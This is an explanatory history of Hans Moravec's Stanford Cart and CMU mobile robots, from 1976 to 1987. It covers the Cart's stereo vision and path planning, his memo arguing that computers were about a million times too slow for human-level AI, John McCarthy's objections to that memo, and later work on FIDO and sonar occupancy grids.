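# Hans Moravec's raw-power argument and his mobile robots, 1976 to 1987

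## Who is Hans Moravec, and how well did his Stanford robot drive?

Hans Moravec is an Austrian-born Canadian roboticist. He spent the 1970s at Stanford University programming the Stanford Cart, an electric vehicle with a television camera, to find its own way around obstacles. In a 1976 memo, "The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence", he argued that artificial intelligence (AI) lagged mainly because computers were about a million times too slow, and less because theory was missing. He continued to make this raw-power argument after moving to Carnegie Mellon University in 1980, including in his book *Mind Children* (1988). He had experienced the shortage of computing speed himself while working on the Cart, and its 1979 runs produced a detailed record of what went wrong and why.

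Moravec was born in 1948 in Kautzen, Austria, and moved to Montreal in 1953. According to his curriculum vitae, *Hans P. Moravec*, he built his first robot at ten from tin cans, batteries, lights and a motor. For a master's degree at the University of Western Ontario he built another, with whiskers and photoelectric eyes, and ran it from a minicomputer. He came to Stanford in 1971 specifically to work on the Cart, and stayed nine years.

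In his doctoral thesis, *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World*, Moravec (1980) argued that moving robots lie on the direct path to "human equivalence", his term for a machine with as much information-processing capacity as a human nervous system. He reasoned by analogy with evolution. Plants and stationary animals have neither imaging eyes nor complex nervous systems. Octopuses and squid have both, although most other molluscs are slow, nearly blind shellfish. The analogy rests on a few lineages, and Moravec himself called it a prejudgement that he did not want to force on others.

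His thesis advisers were Tom Binford and John McCarthy, who had started the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (SAIL) in 1963. From 1966 to 1979 SAIL occupied the D.C. Power building, in the foothills above the campus. Everyone there shared one central computer, which divided its time among dozens of users. SailDart, an archive of the laboratory's files, lists a PDP-6 in 1966, a PDP-10 with the KA-10 processor in 1968, and a PDP-10 with the faster KL-10 in 1976. The PDP-10, made by the Digital Equipment Corporation, was the standard computer of AI laboratories in that decade. The KA-10 is commonly rated at about a million instructions a second, or 1 MIPS, and the KL-10 at about five times that. *Stanford Cart* (Earnest, 2012), a history by SAIL's former executive officer, gives lower figures of 0.65 and 2.5 MIPS.

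### From lunar testbed to sliding camera

James Adams, a mechanical engineering student, built the Cart in 1960–61 to find out whether a driver on Earth could steer a vehicle on the Moon by television. Earnest recounts that with the two-and-a-half-second round-trip delay, drivers lost reliable control above about 0.3 km/h. Earnest found the vehicle unused in 1966 and recruited Rodney Schmidt, an electrical engineering student, to put it under computer control. Schmidt's program eventually followed a white line at about 1.3 km/h in controlled lighting. A raised camera picks up many bright objects besides the line, and Moravec recorded that the program worked only occasionally and put a heavy load on the PDP-6.

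Bruce Baumgart, another student, then planned to model the surroundings in detail and locate the Cart by comparing camera pictures with computer-drawn ones. The computer drawing went reasonably well, but the radio link he rebuilt was so faulty that the Cart moved in the opposite direction to the command one time in three.

Moravec repaired the link and spent a lot of time driving the Cart by remote control from his office. In October 1973 he misjudged the edge of a ramp and tipped it over, and battery acid ran into the electronics. He lost nine months trying to repair and rebuild the television transmitter. A commercial one cost 4,000 dollars, about ten times what SAIL had ever spent on the Cart's hardware. McCarthy agreed to buy one if Moravec first demonstrated some computer vision. Within a month Moravec had a program that picked distinctive patches out of one picture and found them again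 in another. Its two routines, the interest operator and the correlator, became the core of everything the Cart did afterwards.

He used them first to drive the Cart straight down a road by tracking points on the horizon. The Cart moved in lurches, each needing at most 15 seconds of computing on the KA-10. Avoiding obstacles was harder because the program had to measure distances. Moravec first tried motion stereo, which calculates distance from how far objects appear to shift between pictures taken before and after a move. The Cart's movements were imprecise, so the program had to solve for the movement and the distances together, and mistaken matches that slipped through made the answer wrong 10 to 20% of the time. If these errors were independent, a run of twenty moves would avoid them about one time in eight at the 10% rate and about one time in 87 at the 20% rate.

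Around this time Moravec kept lizards. Their eyes sat on opposite sides of the head, which ruled out stereo vision, but before pouncing on a fly a lizard would fix one eye on it and sway its head slowly from side to side. Moravec gave the Cart the same movement. Victor Scheinman, a robot designer at the laboratory, supplied a motorized track that slid the camera sideways in exact steps. The spacing of the pictures was now known in advance, so measuring the distance to an object no longer depended on how far the Cart had rolled.

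### One driving cycle

The finished Cart was about a metre in each dimension and weighed about 100 kilograms. It carried no computer. It broadcast television pictures to the KL-10, which converted each one into an array of about 256 by 256 numbers, each representing one of 64 shades of grey. The KL-10 sent commands back by citizens' band radio. The motors were either on or off, and the Cart had no sensor to measure the effect of a command. A run began when the operator typed a destination, for example 50 metres ahead and 20 to the right.

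At every stop the camera took nine pictures at intervals of 6.5 centimetres. The interest operator then picked about 30 features from the middle picture, each a small patch that the correlator had a fair chance of finding again. A blank patch is useless for this, and so is a plain edge, because every stretch of an edge looks like the next. Moravec therefore compared neighbouring pixels in four directions: horizontal, vertical and the two diagonals. For each direction the program squared the brightness differences and added them up over a small window, and it kept the smallest of the four sums. With P(i, j) for the brightness of a pixel and W for the window, the interest measure is

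$$I(W)=\min_{(a,b)}\ \sum_{W}\left[P(i,j)-P(i+a,\,j+b)\right]^2,\qquad (a,b)\in\{(0,1),(1,0),(1,1),(1,-1)\}$$

Take two invented windows, three pixels square, and count only the pairs that lie inside the window:

| Window, row by row | Horizontal | Vertical | Diagonal down-right | Diagonal down-left | Interest measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge: 10 10 20 / 10 10 20 / 10 10 20 | 300 | 0 | 200 | 200 | 0 |
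| Corner: 10 10 10 / 10 20 20 / 10 20 20 | 200 | 200 | 300 | 200 | 200 |

The edge has strong contrast, but brightness does not change along it, so the minimum is zero. At the corner, brightness changes in every direction, and the score is 200. The program accepted a window only if its score was the highest in a five-by-five block of overlapping or touching windows, which spread the features across the picture instead of bunching them on one high-contrast object. A whole picture took about 75 milliseconds on the KL-10. The operator had known faults. Edges at angles midway between the four directions could pass as corners. So could the spot where a distant object showed from behind a near one, which has no definite distance.

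The correlator then looked for each feature in the other eight pictures. It worked from coarse to fine. Starting with copies of the pictures shrunk sixteenfold, it matched a blurry six-by-six patch that covered a large part of the scene, and then searched only the matched area at twice the resolution, and so on down to full detail. The score for each trial position was

$$\frac{2\sum_k u_k v_k}{\sum_k u_k^2+\sum_k v_k^2}$$

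Here u is the brightness of each pixel in the stored patch and v is the brightness of the corresponding pixel in the new picture, each measured relative to its own patch's average. Identical patches score 1. Moravec calculated that finding an eight-by-eight patch in a full picture this way took about 150 times fewer pixel comparisons than a plain scan. The method also used the surrounding scene to avoid matching similar patches elsewhere. He had cut the inner loop to three machine instructions per pixel. Finding one feature took about 50 milliseconds, and about one match in ten was wrong.

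Slider stereo was Moravec's way of living with that error rate. The nearer an object is, the more it shifts between two camera positions, according to

$$\text{distance}=\frac{f\,b}{d}$$

where b is the separation of the positions, d the shift in pixels and f the focal length in pixels (about 222 for the Cart's 60-degree lens and 256 picture columns). For a chair 5 metres away, the two ends of the 52-centimetre track give a shift of about 23 pixels, and an error of one pixel changes the distance by about 20 centimetres. Two neighbouring positions give a shift of only about 3 pixels, and the same error changes the distance by about 1.7 metres.

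Nine pictures make 36 pairs, and for each pair the program added a small bell curve to a histogram of possible distances. The curve was narrower when the two camera positions were farther apart, and its area was larger when the match was better. A peak formed because correct matches clustered at one distance while wrong ones scattered. Two or three correct matches out of eight were usually enough for a clear peak, and the program dropped any feature whose peak was too low.

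After each move the program also had to work out where the Cart now stood. It searched the new middle picture for the old features and measured their distances afresh. Then it checked them against one another. Two fixed objects stay the same distance apart however the Cart moves, so a feature whose distances to most of the others had changed was probably a mistake. The program deleted the worst offender and repeated the check until the remaining disagreements were no larger than the expected measuring error, which typically left 10 to 20 features. From these it computed the Cart's own motion, as the rotation R and shift t that minimize

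$$\sum_i \frac{\lVert R\,p_i+t-q_i\rVert^2}{\sigma_i^2}$$

where p and q are a feature's positions before and after the move and σ is the uncertainty. The pruning and this solution depended on a single match per feature between the old and new middle pictures, without the redundancy of the nine-picture scan. Most of the later trouble came from here.

Path planning was simpler. The program treated each feature at obstacle height as a circle on the floor, enlarged every circle by the Cart's radius, and shrank the Cart to a point. The shortest route is then the path of a string laid loosely between the circles and pulled tight. Moravec worked out an exact method but used an approximation that needed less computation and found the best route about 90% of the time in random tests with about fifty obstacles. Because the program could predict the Cart's response only to within about 20%, it left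 a margin of about half a metre around everything. The Cart drove only the first 0.75 metres of the route before the whole cycle began again.

### The last week in the old building

The complete system was ready only two weeks before SAIL was due to leave the D.C. Power building in 1979, and Moravec spent the first week fixing bugs. Each move of about a metre took 10 to 15 minutes on a lightly loaded KL-10, so the robot covered 3 to 5 metres an hour. The computer was lightly loaded on some nights between 2 and 6 a.m. and on some weekend mornings, and the video system's battery lasted at most five hours. Moravec completed three long runs and recorded two false starts.

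On the first indoor run, the Cart wove around a chair, a large twenty-sided cardboard solid that stood in for a rock, and a cardboard tree. After about 16 metres it came to a cluttered wall and backed up several times as the program searched for a way round. The second course had two overlapping rows of obstacles. The Cart backed up twice to get around the first row and had started to line up with a barely wide enough gap in the second when Moravec had to stop the run, because the battery was failing and other users were adding to the computer's load. He judged both runs nearly perfect.

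The false starts took place on almost the same two-row course. The first row held a chair, a small potted cypress and a cardboard tree. The program detected the chair immediately and the cypress after the second move. It never detected the cardboard tree, and its planned path ran straight into the tree. Moravec put another chair just in front of the tree, and the next attempt succeeded.

Outdoors, the program lost track of the Cart's position. It greatly underestimated the Cart's movement at almost every lurch, so objects mapped early in the run appeared a second time in new places, until the map showed a clear path as blocked. Moravec restarted the program to erase the map. The Cart was then four metres from the icosahedron, but the program failed to detect it, and the Cart drove into it. Moravec moved the icosahedron aside by hand and let the run continue. The Cart later squeezed past a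 cardboard tree that the program had detected only just in time.

The preface to Moravec's thesis overstates this record. It mentions "several" successful 20-metre indoor courses, but the chapter on the runs describes two, one of which was unfinished and depended on the extra chair. A later caption on his web pages, *Slow, risky 3D navigation (1 MIPS)*, is more accurate. It describes the Cart as becoming "navigationally confused about every 20 meters", which was roughly the length of a run.

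Even so, McCarthy (1980) wrote in a letter of recommendation that computer scientists had pursued the goal for almost 20 years and that Moravec's program was the first to reach it among ordinary objects. He was praising his own student, but "ordinary objects" fairly describes where the program worked. It never missed a chair in front of the Cart, and usually tracked five to ten features on one. It missed the white cardboard shapes about half the time, because at close range their blank faces had no features for the interest operator to pick.

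Shakey, the robot that SRI (the Stanford Research Institute) built in the late 1960s, had the opposite strengths. It operated among large, uniformly coloured blocks and clean walls, and its vision program relied on edges, with occasional help from a laser rangefinder. Moravec had designed his patch matching for cluttered, textured scenes, and he noted the irony that it did poorly in the only surroundings Shakey could handle. He thought combining the two methods might work better than using either alone.

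### How much was the computer's fault?

Slow computing caused some of the Cart's trouble outdoors. The sun moved while the KL-10 worked, and shadows shifted by up to half a metre between one lurch and the next. The interest operator picked out sharp borders like those of the shadows, so the program was measuring the Cart's motion against landmarks that were also moving. On a computer a hundred times faster, the shadows would have shifted by less than a centimetre. Slow computing also made runs last three to five hours, and they were possible only on certain nights, so Moravec had very few chances to find a fault, correct it and try again.

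Other causes were unrelated to speed. The camera could not handle glaring white cardboard and deep shadow in the same picture. The Cart also had no wheel sensors, and Moravec thought that feedback on steering and distance would almost certainly have made the outdoor run succeed despite the poor pictures.

Moravec later corrected a fault in the program that he wrote might, in retrospect, count as "a trivial bug". The program roughly predicted where each command would take the Cart, but it did not use that prediction when it discarded inconsistent features. When there were few good matches, it could therefore keep a set of wrong ones that happened to agree and discard the right ones. Moravec added the prediction as one more, heavily weighted, feature and ran the program again on the stored outdoor pictures. Almost all the position errors disappeared, although the computer and the moving shadows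 were the same.

The collisions had a similar explanation. Each time, the nine-picture scan had correctly located a few points on the obstacle, but the pruning had then discarded them. Moravec concluded that if the path planner had used the points before pruning, the program would have missed no real obstacle, though it would occasionally have swerved around one that wasn't there. He never tried either change on the moving Cart because the new quarters on campus were too cramped, so his evidence was a replay for the first change and an inspection of the program's internal data for the second.

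About a third of the 10 to 15 minutes of running time went on extracting usable images from a poor digitizer, the device that turned the television signal into numbers. A modern one would have made that step almost instantaneous. Perhaps half of the rest went on repetitive array arithmetic that a special-purpose processor could have taken over. Moravec expected that these changes, along with more memory and tidier code, would make the program run five times faster with equipment already on sale.

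Yet slowness also limited which methods he could try. The program already strained the KL-10, and he considered any improvement that slowed it further just about out of the question. This made edge finding, his own suggestion for handling blank cardboard, hard to adopt, because he said it took a lot of computation. Even a fivefold speedup would have left the Cart moving at 15 to 25 metres an hour, while Schmidt's line follower had managed about 1,300. Matching that speed through faster processing alone would have required a computer about 260 to 430 times as fast as the KL-10, and the program still could not have inferred the presence of a clean, blank wall.

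## Why did Moravec think computers were a million times too slow?

Moravec made his estimate in *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, a memo dated 12 May 1976, three years before the Cart's long runs. He used evidence from the animal kingdom to argue that intelligence is easier to build than many people assumed. He then calculated how far the PDP-10's power fell short of a human nervous system's, and when the missing power would become affordable.

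### Octopuses, crows and aeroplanes

The last common ancestor of octopuses and vertebrates was something like a hydra, with two layers of cells and a simple net of nerves. Moravec described a Jacques Cousteau film in which an octopus finds a lobster in a corked fishbowl. After probing the bowl and retreating to its den several times, the octopus grips the bowl with three arms and the cork with a fourth, and pulls. He also cited crows and ravens, which can recognize groups of up to seven things without counting, compared with three or four for people. Birds do their most flexible learning with forebrain regions that mammals lack, so he counted their abilities as another case of independent evolution.

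Moravec reasoned that if evolution had produced problem solvers several times, from different parts, engineers should be able to build one too. But his evidence on octopuses consisted of two television films and a few controlled experiments, and none of the animals he cited matches human ability. He himself noted that no other species had developed a culture comparable to ours.

He also explained how trial and error could design something as complicated as a brain. For an imaginary device with 30 parts and two options for each part, trying every combination takes about a billion trials. Building it as six subassemblies of five parts each takes 6 × 32 = 192 trials, plus 64 or so to plan the whole. But a device built in stages will probably use more parts than the best possible design and work less efficiently.

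Plenty of power makes that inefficiency tolerable, which led Moravec to his comparison with flight. Birds, bats and insects had shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible, but it was still "heartbreakingly difficult" with too little power for the weight, as in Samuel Langley's steam-driven aircraft. "With enough power anything will fly," Moravec wrote, even a roof shingle, and engineers can refine lift and turbulence later, on aircraft that already fly.

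Moravec thought AI was like a crude aircraft that had already been built and could now benefit from more power. He asserted that brute-force solutions, which use massive computation in place of cleverness, were already known for most AI problems, but that the computers of the time were too slow to run them.

### Comparing the PDP-10 with the eye

Physiologists had found that some small groups of neurons near the retina perform simple local operations, such as detecting edges, curvature or motion. Moravec used these operations as his unit of work. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, so he treated what the eye sends to the brain as a picture of a million pixels. The visual cortex is about a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that performs one simple operation, so he assumed that it performs a thousand such operations on every picture. At ten pictures a second, that makes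 10,000 operations a second, each on a million pixels.

On the KA-10, one such operation took at least 10 seconds for a picture of 256 by 256 pixels, even in carefully written machine code. A million-pixel picture is about 16 times larger and would take 160 seconds. The shortfall is therefore

$$10{,}000\ \text{operations per second}\times 160\ \text{seconds per operation}=1.6\ \text{million}$$

A program can skip parts of a picture that do not matter, and Moravec allowed a factor of about ten for this. He rounded the result down to 100,000.

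The estimate depends heavily on Moravec's assumption that the visual cortex computes as intensively as the retina, and also on the figure of 10 seconds to process a picture on a KA-10. The Cart's interest operator later scanned a whole picture in about 75 milliseconds on a KL-10, which would be about 0.4 seconds on a KA-10. The comparison is loose because the interest operator scored small windows and did not compute a new value for every pixel. Still, the difference of about 25 times suggests how much the estimated shortfall could change with the choice of operation and the quality of the code.

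### Measuring a brain in bits

For the whole brain, Moravec wanted a measure that would apply equally to neurons and transistors. He started from the idea that a thing which computes a lot changes state in complicated and unexpected ways, whereas a rock just sits there. Suppose a system can move from its present state to any of N next states, where state i has probability p and takes an expected time t to reach. Its compute power, in bits per second, is

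$$CP=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{-p_i\log_2 p_i}{t_i}$$

If all the next states are equally likely and take the same time t, this simplifies to

$$CP=\frac{\log_2 N}{t}$$

A coin tossed once a second has a compute power of one bit per second. A display that counts 1, 2, 3 has none for an adult who can predict it, but may have some for a small child. Moravec accepted that the amount of computing was therefore "in the mind of the beholder".

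The formula measures how many different things a system could do, without separating the useful ones from the rest, so a system can score highly by behaving randomly. Forty billion coins, all tossed again every millisecond, would score as high as Moravec's estimate for the human brain. Moravec did use the formula roughly as a measure of possibilities. In *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* (1978), he explained that he had compared all the ways evolution could connect a brain's neurons with all the programs someone could write for a PDP-10.

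The KA-10 executed about one instruction per microsecond. Each instruction combined one of 2⁵ commands, one of 2⁴ accumulators (fast storage registers) and one of 2¹⁸ memory locations, so there were 2²⁷ possibilities and the machine's compute power was at most 27 million bits per second. Many sequences of instructions give the same result in a different order, however. Moravec assumed that order never mattered within one second, or a million instructions, and divided the number of possible outcomes by the number of ways to order them:

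$$27\times10^6-\log_2(10^6!)\approx 27\times10^6-18.5\times10^6=8.5\times10^6\ \text{bits per second}$$

For the brain he assumed 40 billion neurons, each either firing or not firing, and each able to switch once a millisecond:

$$\frac{\log_2 2^{40\times10^9}}{10^{-3}\ \text{s}}=40\times10^{12}\ \text{bits per second}$$

Moravec called this "about a million times" the KA-10's maximum, but the ratio is 4.7 million. On a chart he added the following year, the KA-10 falls between a slug and a bee.

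The ratio varies greatly depending on what one compares. All the figures for compute power below come from the memo, and dividing 40 trillion by each one gives the shortfall.

| What the brain is compared with | Compute power (bits per second) | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| The KA-10's components, rewired for each task | 1 trillion | 40 |
| The whole KA-10, running the best possible machine code | 8.5 million | 4.7 million |
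| One user's share of the machine | 1 million | 40 million |
| One user's share, in a fairly efficient high-level language | 100,000 | 400 million |
| One user's share, in an interpreted language | 10,000 | 4 billion |

Moravec conceded that much of the gap came from comparing the brain and the computer on different terms. He let the brain's neurons connect in any way, but held the KA-10 to its fixed set of instructions. If an engineer could rewire the KA-10's roughly 100,000 switching devices for every new task, the gap would be only a factor of 40. He held the KA-10 to its instructions because designing a special circuit takes far longer than writing a program. Most of the millionfold shortfall therefore comes from making the machine easy to reprogram, and only a small part comes from the speed and number of its components.

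The assumptions about neurons affect the ratio less, but they still change it. Elsewhere in the memo Moravec wrote that animals of near-human intelligence have a hundred billion neurons, which would raise the ratio to about 12 million. He also assumed that every neuron could switch independently every millisecond, because he saw no particular reason why it could not. If neurons switched ten times a second, the ratio would fall to about 47,000. He left out information stored chemically inside the cells because he lacked accepted evidence for it, but including it would raise the ratio.

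In the 1978 essay, Moravec argued that his two estimates agreed, because the visual cortex is about a tenth of the brain. Scaled up to the whole brain, the vision estimate implies that computers were about one million times too slow, or 16 million times without the allowance for skipped work. His other estimate, 4.7 million, lies between these figures. The agreement is encouraging, but both calculations assume that neurons throughout the brain work as efficiently as the few circuits that biologists had traced.

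### A million computers for a million dollars

Moravec next traced the price of a transistor, which fell from 100 dollars in 1951 to one dollar in 1960 and 8 cents in 1965. By 1976 a five-dollar pocket calculator contained transistors that cost about a twentieth of a cent each. That is a 200,000-fold fall in 25 years, or slightly more than tenfold every five years. Moravec also noticed that prices fell faster when a product reached a mass market, as transistor radios had in the early 1960s. He thought microprocessors were about to reach one too, in washing machines, televisions and cars. He therefore predicted a hundredfold fall over the next five years and the usual tenfold fall over the five after that.

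His starting point was the LSI-11, a small computer that sold for under 500 dollars in large quantities. With another 500 dollars' worth of memory it was somewhat less powerful than a KA-10. The forecast follows by division:

| Year | Cost of one such machine | Machines for a million dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 1,000 dollars | 1,000 |
| 1981 | 10 dollars | 100,000 |
| 1986 | 1 dollar | 1,000,000 |

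Moravec expected the equivalent power to come from a smaller number of faster processors. Either way, he predicted that a million dollars would put human equivalence "within reach" in ten years.

The date depends on the burst of price cutting before 1981. At the usual rate of tenfold every five years, a million dollars would not buy a million machines until 1991, and the ratio of 4.7 million would add about three more years. Even the usual rate may have been too high. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (1998), Moravec used a larger data set and found that computer power had doubled every two years from the 1950s to the 1970s, which is slightly less than sixfold every five years, or a thousandfold in 20 years.

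By 1978 Moravec had become more cautious, expecting the necessary power to be available "at great cost in a decade" and cheaply by the end of the century. He calculated that ten thousand of the existing 10-million-dollar supercomputers would be enough, but called the 100-billion-dollar total "an offer easily refused".

Moravec spent nearly half of the 1976 memo on how to connect many separate computers so that they could work as one fast computer. Memory that all the processors could share would have cost far more than the processors, so he had them send each other messages through a network of simple sorting circuits, adapted from a 1968 design by K. E. Batcher. Every processor sends a message labelled with a destination and a priority. The circuits group the messages by destination, with the most urgent first in each group, and insert one blank message at the head of each group. A row of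 switches then swaps the contents of each blank with those of the urgent message behind it. When a second set of circuits sorts everything by sender, the blanks carry the urgent messages to their destinations. Each sender gets back either a blank, which serves as a receipt, or its own undelivered message.

Moravec calculated that a network for 1,024 processors would need about four chips per processor and deliver a message in one or two microseconds. A network for a million processors would need about 13 chips per processor. He described his ideas for programming the machine as "only partly baked". One was a parallel version of the AI programming language Lisp, in which a processor would hand each argument of a function to another free processor and combine the answers when they came back.

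Moravec thought the shortage of computing power was obvious, yet few people talked about it. He wrote that early AI researchers had known their machines might be much too small, but had hoped that mathematics and better hardware would soon make up the difference. Computers had since improved tenfold every five years, and the results were still "embarrassingly sparse". He blamed the silence on wishful thinking, snobbery, and the fear that AI would lose funding if it looked impractical. He thought influential researchers wanted to discover the laws of intelligence as physicists discover laws of nature, and looked down on engineering. He asked where space travel would be if Robert Goddard and Wernher von Braun had looked for universal laws of rocket construction before building any rockets. He named none of the researchers he was accusing, so the charge rests on his own impressions of the field.

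### McCarthy's objections

McCarthy filed his *Comments on "The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence" by Hans Moravec* (1976), about a page long, on 29 May, 17 days after the date on the memo. He doubted that existing ideas in AI would necessarily produce human-level intelligence or vision even on machines a billion times as powerful, a thousand times more than Moravec was asking for. He also thought that present computers, if programmed well enough, could reach human-level intelligence and perhaps human-level vision. Both opinions imply that AI was short of ideas. He gave no calculation for either opinion, and he conceded that the shortest path to AI "may well include" Moravec's millionfold increase.

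He called a speculation about battles of wits between sperm whales and giant squid "far out". More seriously, he pointed out that evolution cannot reach every design an engineer can, so machines need not think with networks of neurons just because animals do. He shared Moravec's general optimism, but he called the claim that AI already had brute-force solutions to most of its problems "simply false".

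McCarthy tested that claim with Moravec's own figures, reasoning that a slow computer still finishes the job eventually. If seeing takes a thousand operations on each picture, and a KA-10 needs 160 seconds per operation, it can fully process one picture in 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. A KL-10 would take 32,000 seconds, or about nine hours, so it should be possible to demonstrate the brute-force solution. Moravec's tenfold allowance for skipped work would cut the KL-10's time to a little under an hour, and McCarthy thought the allowance should have been larger.

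This objection is serious because, at least for vision, the method itself was missing in 1976. Moravec had estimated how many operations the visual cortex performs, but he had not specified which ones, so he had no program to leave running overnight.

In *Intelligent Machines* (1977), Moravec described how slow computers hindered his own research. The passage bears on the same question, though he did not present it as an answer to McCarthy. The Cart's program took several minutes to process each picture, and he often needed tens of pictures, or hours of running time, to tell whether a change had helped. Many promising ideas would have slowed the program by another factor of 10 or 100, so a typical run would have taken days or weeks. Some of these ideas needed hardly any new programming, such as taking pictures more often than every two feet, which he was almost certain would improve the results.

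Anyone who tried to develop the program McCarthy was asking for would have had the same problem. At 32,000 seconds a picture, a trial with 30 pictures would occupy an entire KL-10 for 11 days, and a hundred trials would take three years. A slow computer could demonstrate a known method, as McCarthy argued, but it was very poorly suited to finding one. That is a good argument for faster machines, though a weaker one than the claim that the solutions were already known. Moravec still repeated that claim word for word in the 1977 essay.

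McCarthy and Moravec never settled their disagreement over whether computers were fast enough. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), McCarthy still thought that the computers of 30 years earlier had been fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". According to Huxiu's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), a Chinese account of an interview with Moravec at 77, he said this disagreement was the main reason he wrote books and took his case to the public. In his essay *ripples and puddles*, Moravec allowed that it was plausible that existing hardware was enough for reasoning, but he called the idea "preposterous for sensing", because eyes and ears take in megabytes of raw data every second. McCarthy had also been less sure about vision, and in 1976 had promised it only with a "perhaps".

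## What did his Carnegie Mellon robots show about seeing and moving?

Moravec started the Mobile Robot Laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University (CMU) in 1981 with money from the US Office of Naval Research, which hoped to apply the results to underwater robots. He wanted to overcome the slow computing and crude hardware that had held back the Cart. By 1985 his group had an ambitious robot that could barely move, a simple one that worked, and a sonar method that could map a room in less than a minute of computer time.

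### Pluto, Neptune and Uranus

The ambitious robot was the CMU Rover, later renamed Pluto. *The Stanford Cart and The CMU Rover* (Moravec, 1983) describes a cylinder a metre tall and 55 centimetres across, weighing 90 kilograms, with a planned top speed of 10 kilometres an hour. About a dozen onboard processors would handle the motors, sensors and communications, while a VAX-11/780 minicomputer and a fast array processor would handle vision remotely. Pluto had three wheel assemblies, each with separate motors for driving and steering, so in principle it could move in any direction while turning. Moravec wanted this agility because he planned to add an arm, and the base would serve as its shoulder, giving it enormous reach. In one plan, the robot would open an office door and prop it open with its body.

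In January 1983 Moravec wrote that his group had cured an instability in the motor control and expected "baby's first 'steps'" soon. A year later, in *Three Degrees for a Mobile Robot* (1984), he described a robot that "mostly shook and made grinding noises". The glass disks that measured wheel rotation had broken. Running the motors had burned out about one transistor every half hour, because the manufacturer's ratings applied at 25°C and fell by two-thirds at 100°C. The group fixed these faults, but the shaking continued.

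Three numbers describe any movement across a floor: forward speed, sideways speed and rate of turning. Pluto used six motors to control them. When the motions of two wheels didn't quite match, the wheels pulled against each other through the floor, and each motor's processor corrected its own error without accounting for the other motors. A Stanford robot of about the same size had only three motors and moved well under a similar controller. Researchers at Ohio State University had proposed a remedy for walking machines with the same problem, but it required continuously solving a large optimization problem, and no available computer was fast enough. More computing power might therefore have helped Pluto, but so would a simpler design. Moravec concluded that making his vision research depend on such a vehicle had been "a strategic error".

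His group then built Neptune, which was running within three months. It was a tricycle with two cameras, powered through a cable. Its motors turned at a constant rate, so an onboard processor controlled distance and steering by timing how long they ran. It travelled at about 0.8 kilometres an hour and once worked in the rain under an umbrella. The Mobile Robot Laboratory's *Autonomous Mobile Robots* (1986), its annual report for 1985, calls Neptune "an unqualified success" and says Pluto's control problem was still unsolved.

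A third robot, Uranus, was under construction that year. It had four Swedish-designed wheels, each with twelve free-spinning rollers set at 45 degrees around the rim. When the wheels on opposite sides turned in opposite directions, the robot moved sideways. This gave it Pluto's agility with four motors and no steering mechanism. Its designers expected it to reach a metre a second and run for about four hours on batteries.

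### FIDO's faster stereo vision

Charles Thorpe, Larry Matthies and Moravec rewrote the Cart's vision program for Neptune and called the new system FIDO. It ran on the VAX, which they rated at about 1 MIPS, slower than the KL-10 that had driven the Cart.

FIDO used two pictures at each stop, where the Cart had used nine. To make up for the lost redundancy, it searched less of each picture. If the positions of two cameras are known, a point in one picture can appear only along a certain line in the other. FIDO searched a band around that line, which ruled out 90% of the picture. It also used the robot's expected movement to predict where old features would reappear and to decide which to discard. Moravec had worked out this way of discarding features after the Cart's outdoor run but had never tried it on a moving robot.

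These constraints mattered more than the choice of features. In *An Analysis of Interest Operators for FIDO*, Thorpe (1983) built an interest operator to correct the original's defects, but it performed almost identically. In the laboratory's comparisons, the better operators correctly matched about 60% of features in difficult pictures without constraints, and over 90% in easier pictures with all the constraints.

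A step now took 30 to 40 seconds of processing. Careful coding had cut each call to the correlator from 140 milliseconds to 4 or 5. Including delays, a step still took three to four minutes. Neptune crossed a large room in just under an hour, about five times as fast as the Cart, and none of this gain came from a faster processor.

FIDO was still poor at judging how far it had moved. On 24 June 1984 the group placed a large obstacle two metres in front of Neptune and set a destination behind it. They then replayed the stored pictures with different combinations of constraints. Even the best runs underestimated the distance travelled by about 20%. In every run, the motor commands alone predicted distance better than vision did, although vision sometimes measured turns better.

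The researchers wanted each step to take about a second, and calculated that this would need a 30-MIPS computer. They also split the work among several processes. They estimated that with five processes handling images, and no delays from moving pictures and messages around, the image processing would take about 2.5 seconds a step and the program coordinating it about three. FIDO therefore supports both sides of the dispute over raw power, because better methods made it several times faster but the researchers still needed roughly thirty times more speed.

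### Making a sharp map from vague echoes

In 1983 the laboratory agreed to program robots for Denning Mobile Robotics, a small company that used inexpensive Polaroid sonar sensors. Each sensor emits a pulse of sound and measures the distance to the nearest thing that reflects it. The distance is accurate to about 1%, but the beam is 30 degrees wide, so an echo from three metres away could have come from anywhere on an arc about 1.6 metres long. The echo also indicates that the space in front of the arc is probably empty.

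Moravec and Alberto Elfes, a doctoral student, used both facts in *High Resolution Maps from Wide Angle Sonar* (1985). They divided the floor into six-inch squares and gave each square two values between 0 and 1, one for evidence that it was empty and one for evidence that it was occupied. If both values were zero, the square's state was unknown. This map was the first form of the certainty grid, also called an occupancy grid.

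For a reading of distance R, a point at distance δ from the sensor and angle θ from the centre of the beam gets an "empty" value e if it lies in front of the arc, and an "occupied" value o if it lies on the arc:

$$e=\left[1-\left(\frac{\delta-R_{\min}}{R-\varepsilon-R_{\min}}\right)^2\right]\left[1-\left(\frac{2\theta}{\omega}\right)^2\right]$$

$$o=\left[1-\left(\frac{\delta-R}{\varepsilon}\right)^2\right]\left[1-\left(\frac{2\theta}{\omega}\right)^2\right]$$

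Here ω is the width of the beam, ε is the sensor's typical error and R_min is the shortest distance it can measure. Both values are highest on the centre line and fall to zero at the edges of the beam.

The program first combined the evidence for emptiness from all the readings. With E for a cell's running total, each reading changed it to

$$E\leftarrow E+e-Ee$$

The evidence for occupancy needed different treatment, because an echo shows that something is somewhere on the arc, and not that the whole arc is full. The program reduced each cell's o wherever other readings had found empty space, then rescaled the values along the arc so that they added up to 1. Only then did it add them to the cell's running total, O:

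$$o'_i=\frac{o_i(1-E_i)}{\sum_j o_j(1-E_j)},\qquad O_i\leftarrow O_i+o'_i-O_i\,o'_i$$

In an invented example, four cells, A, B, C and D, run from west to east, and an object is in C. The first reading comes from the south, and its arc crosses all four cells with values of 0.4, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.4. After rescaling, C gets 0.8/2.4, or 0.33.

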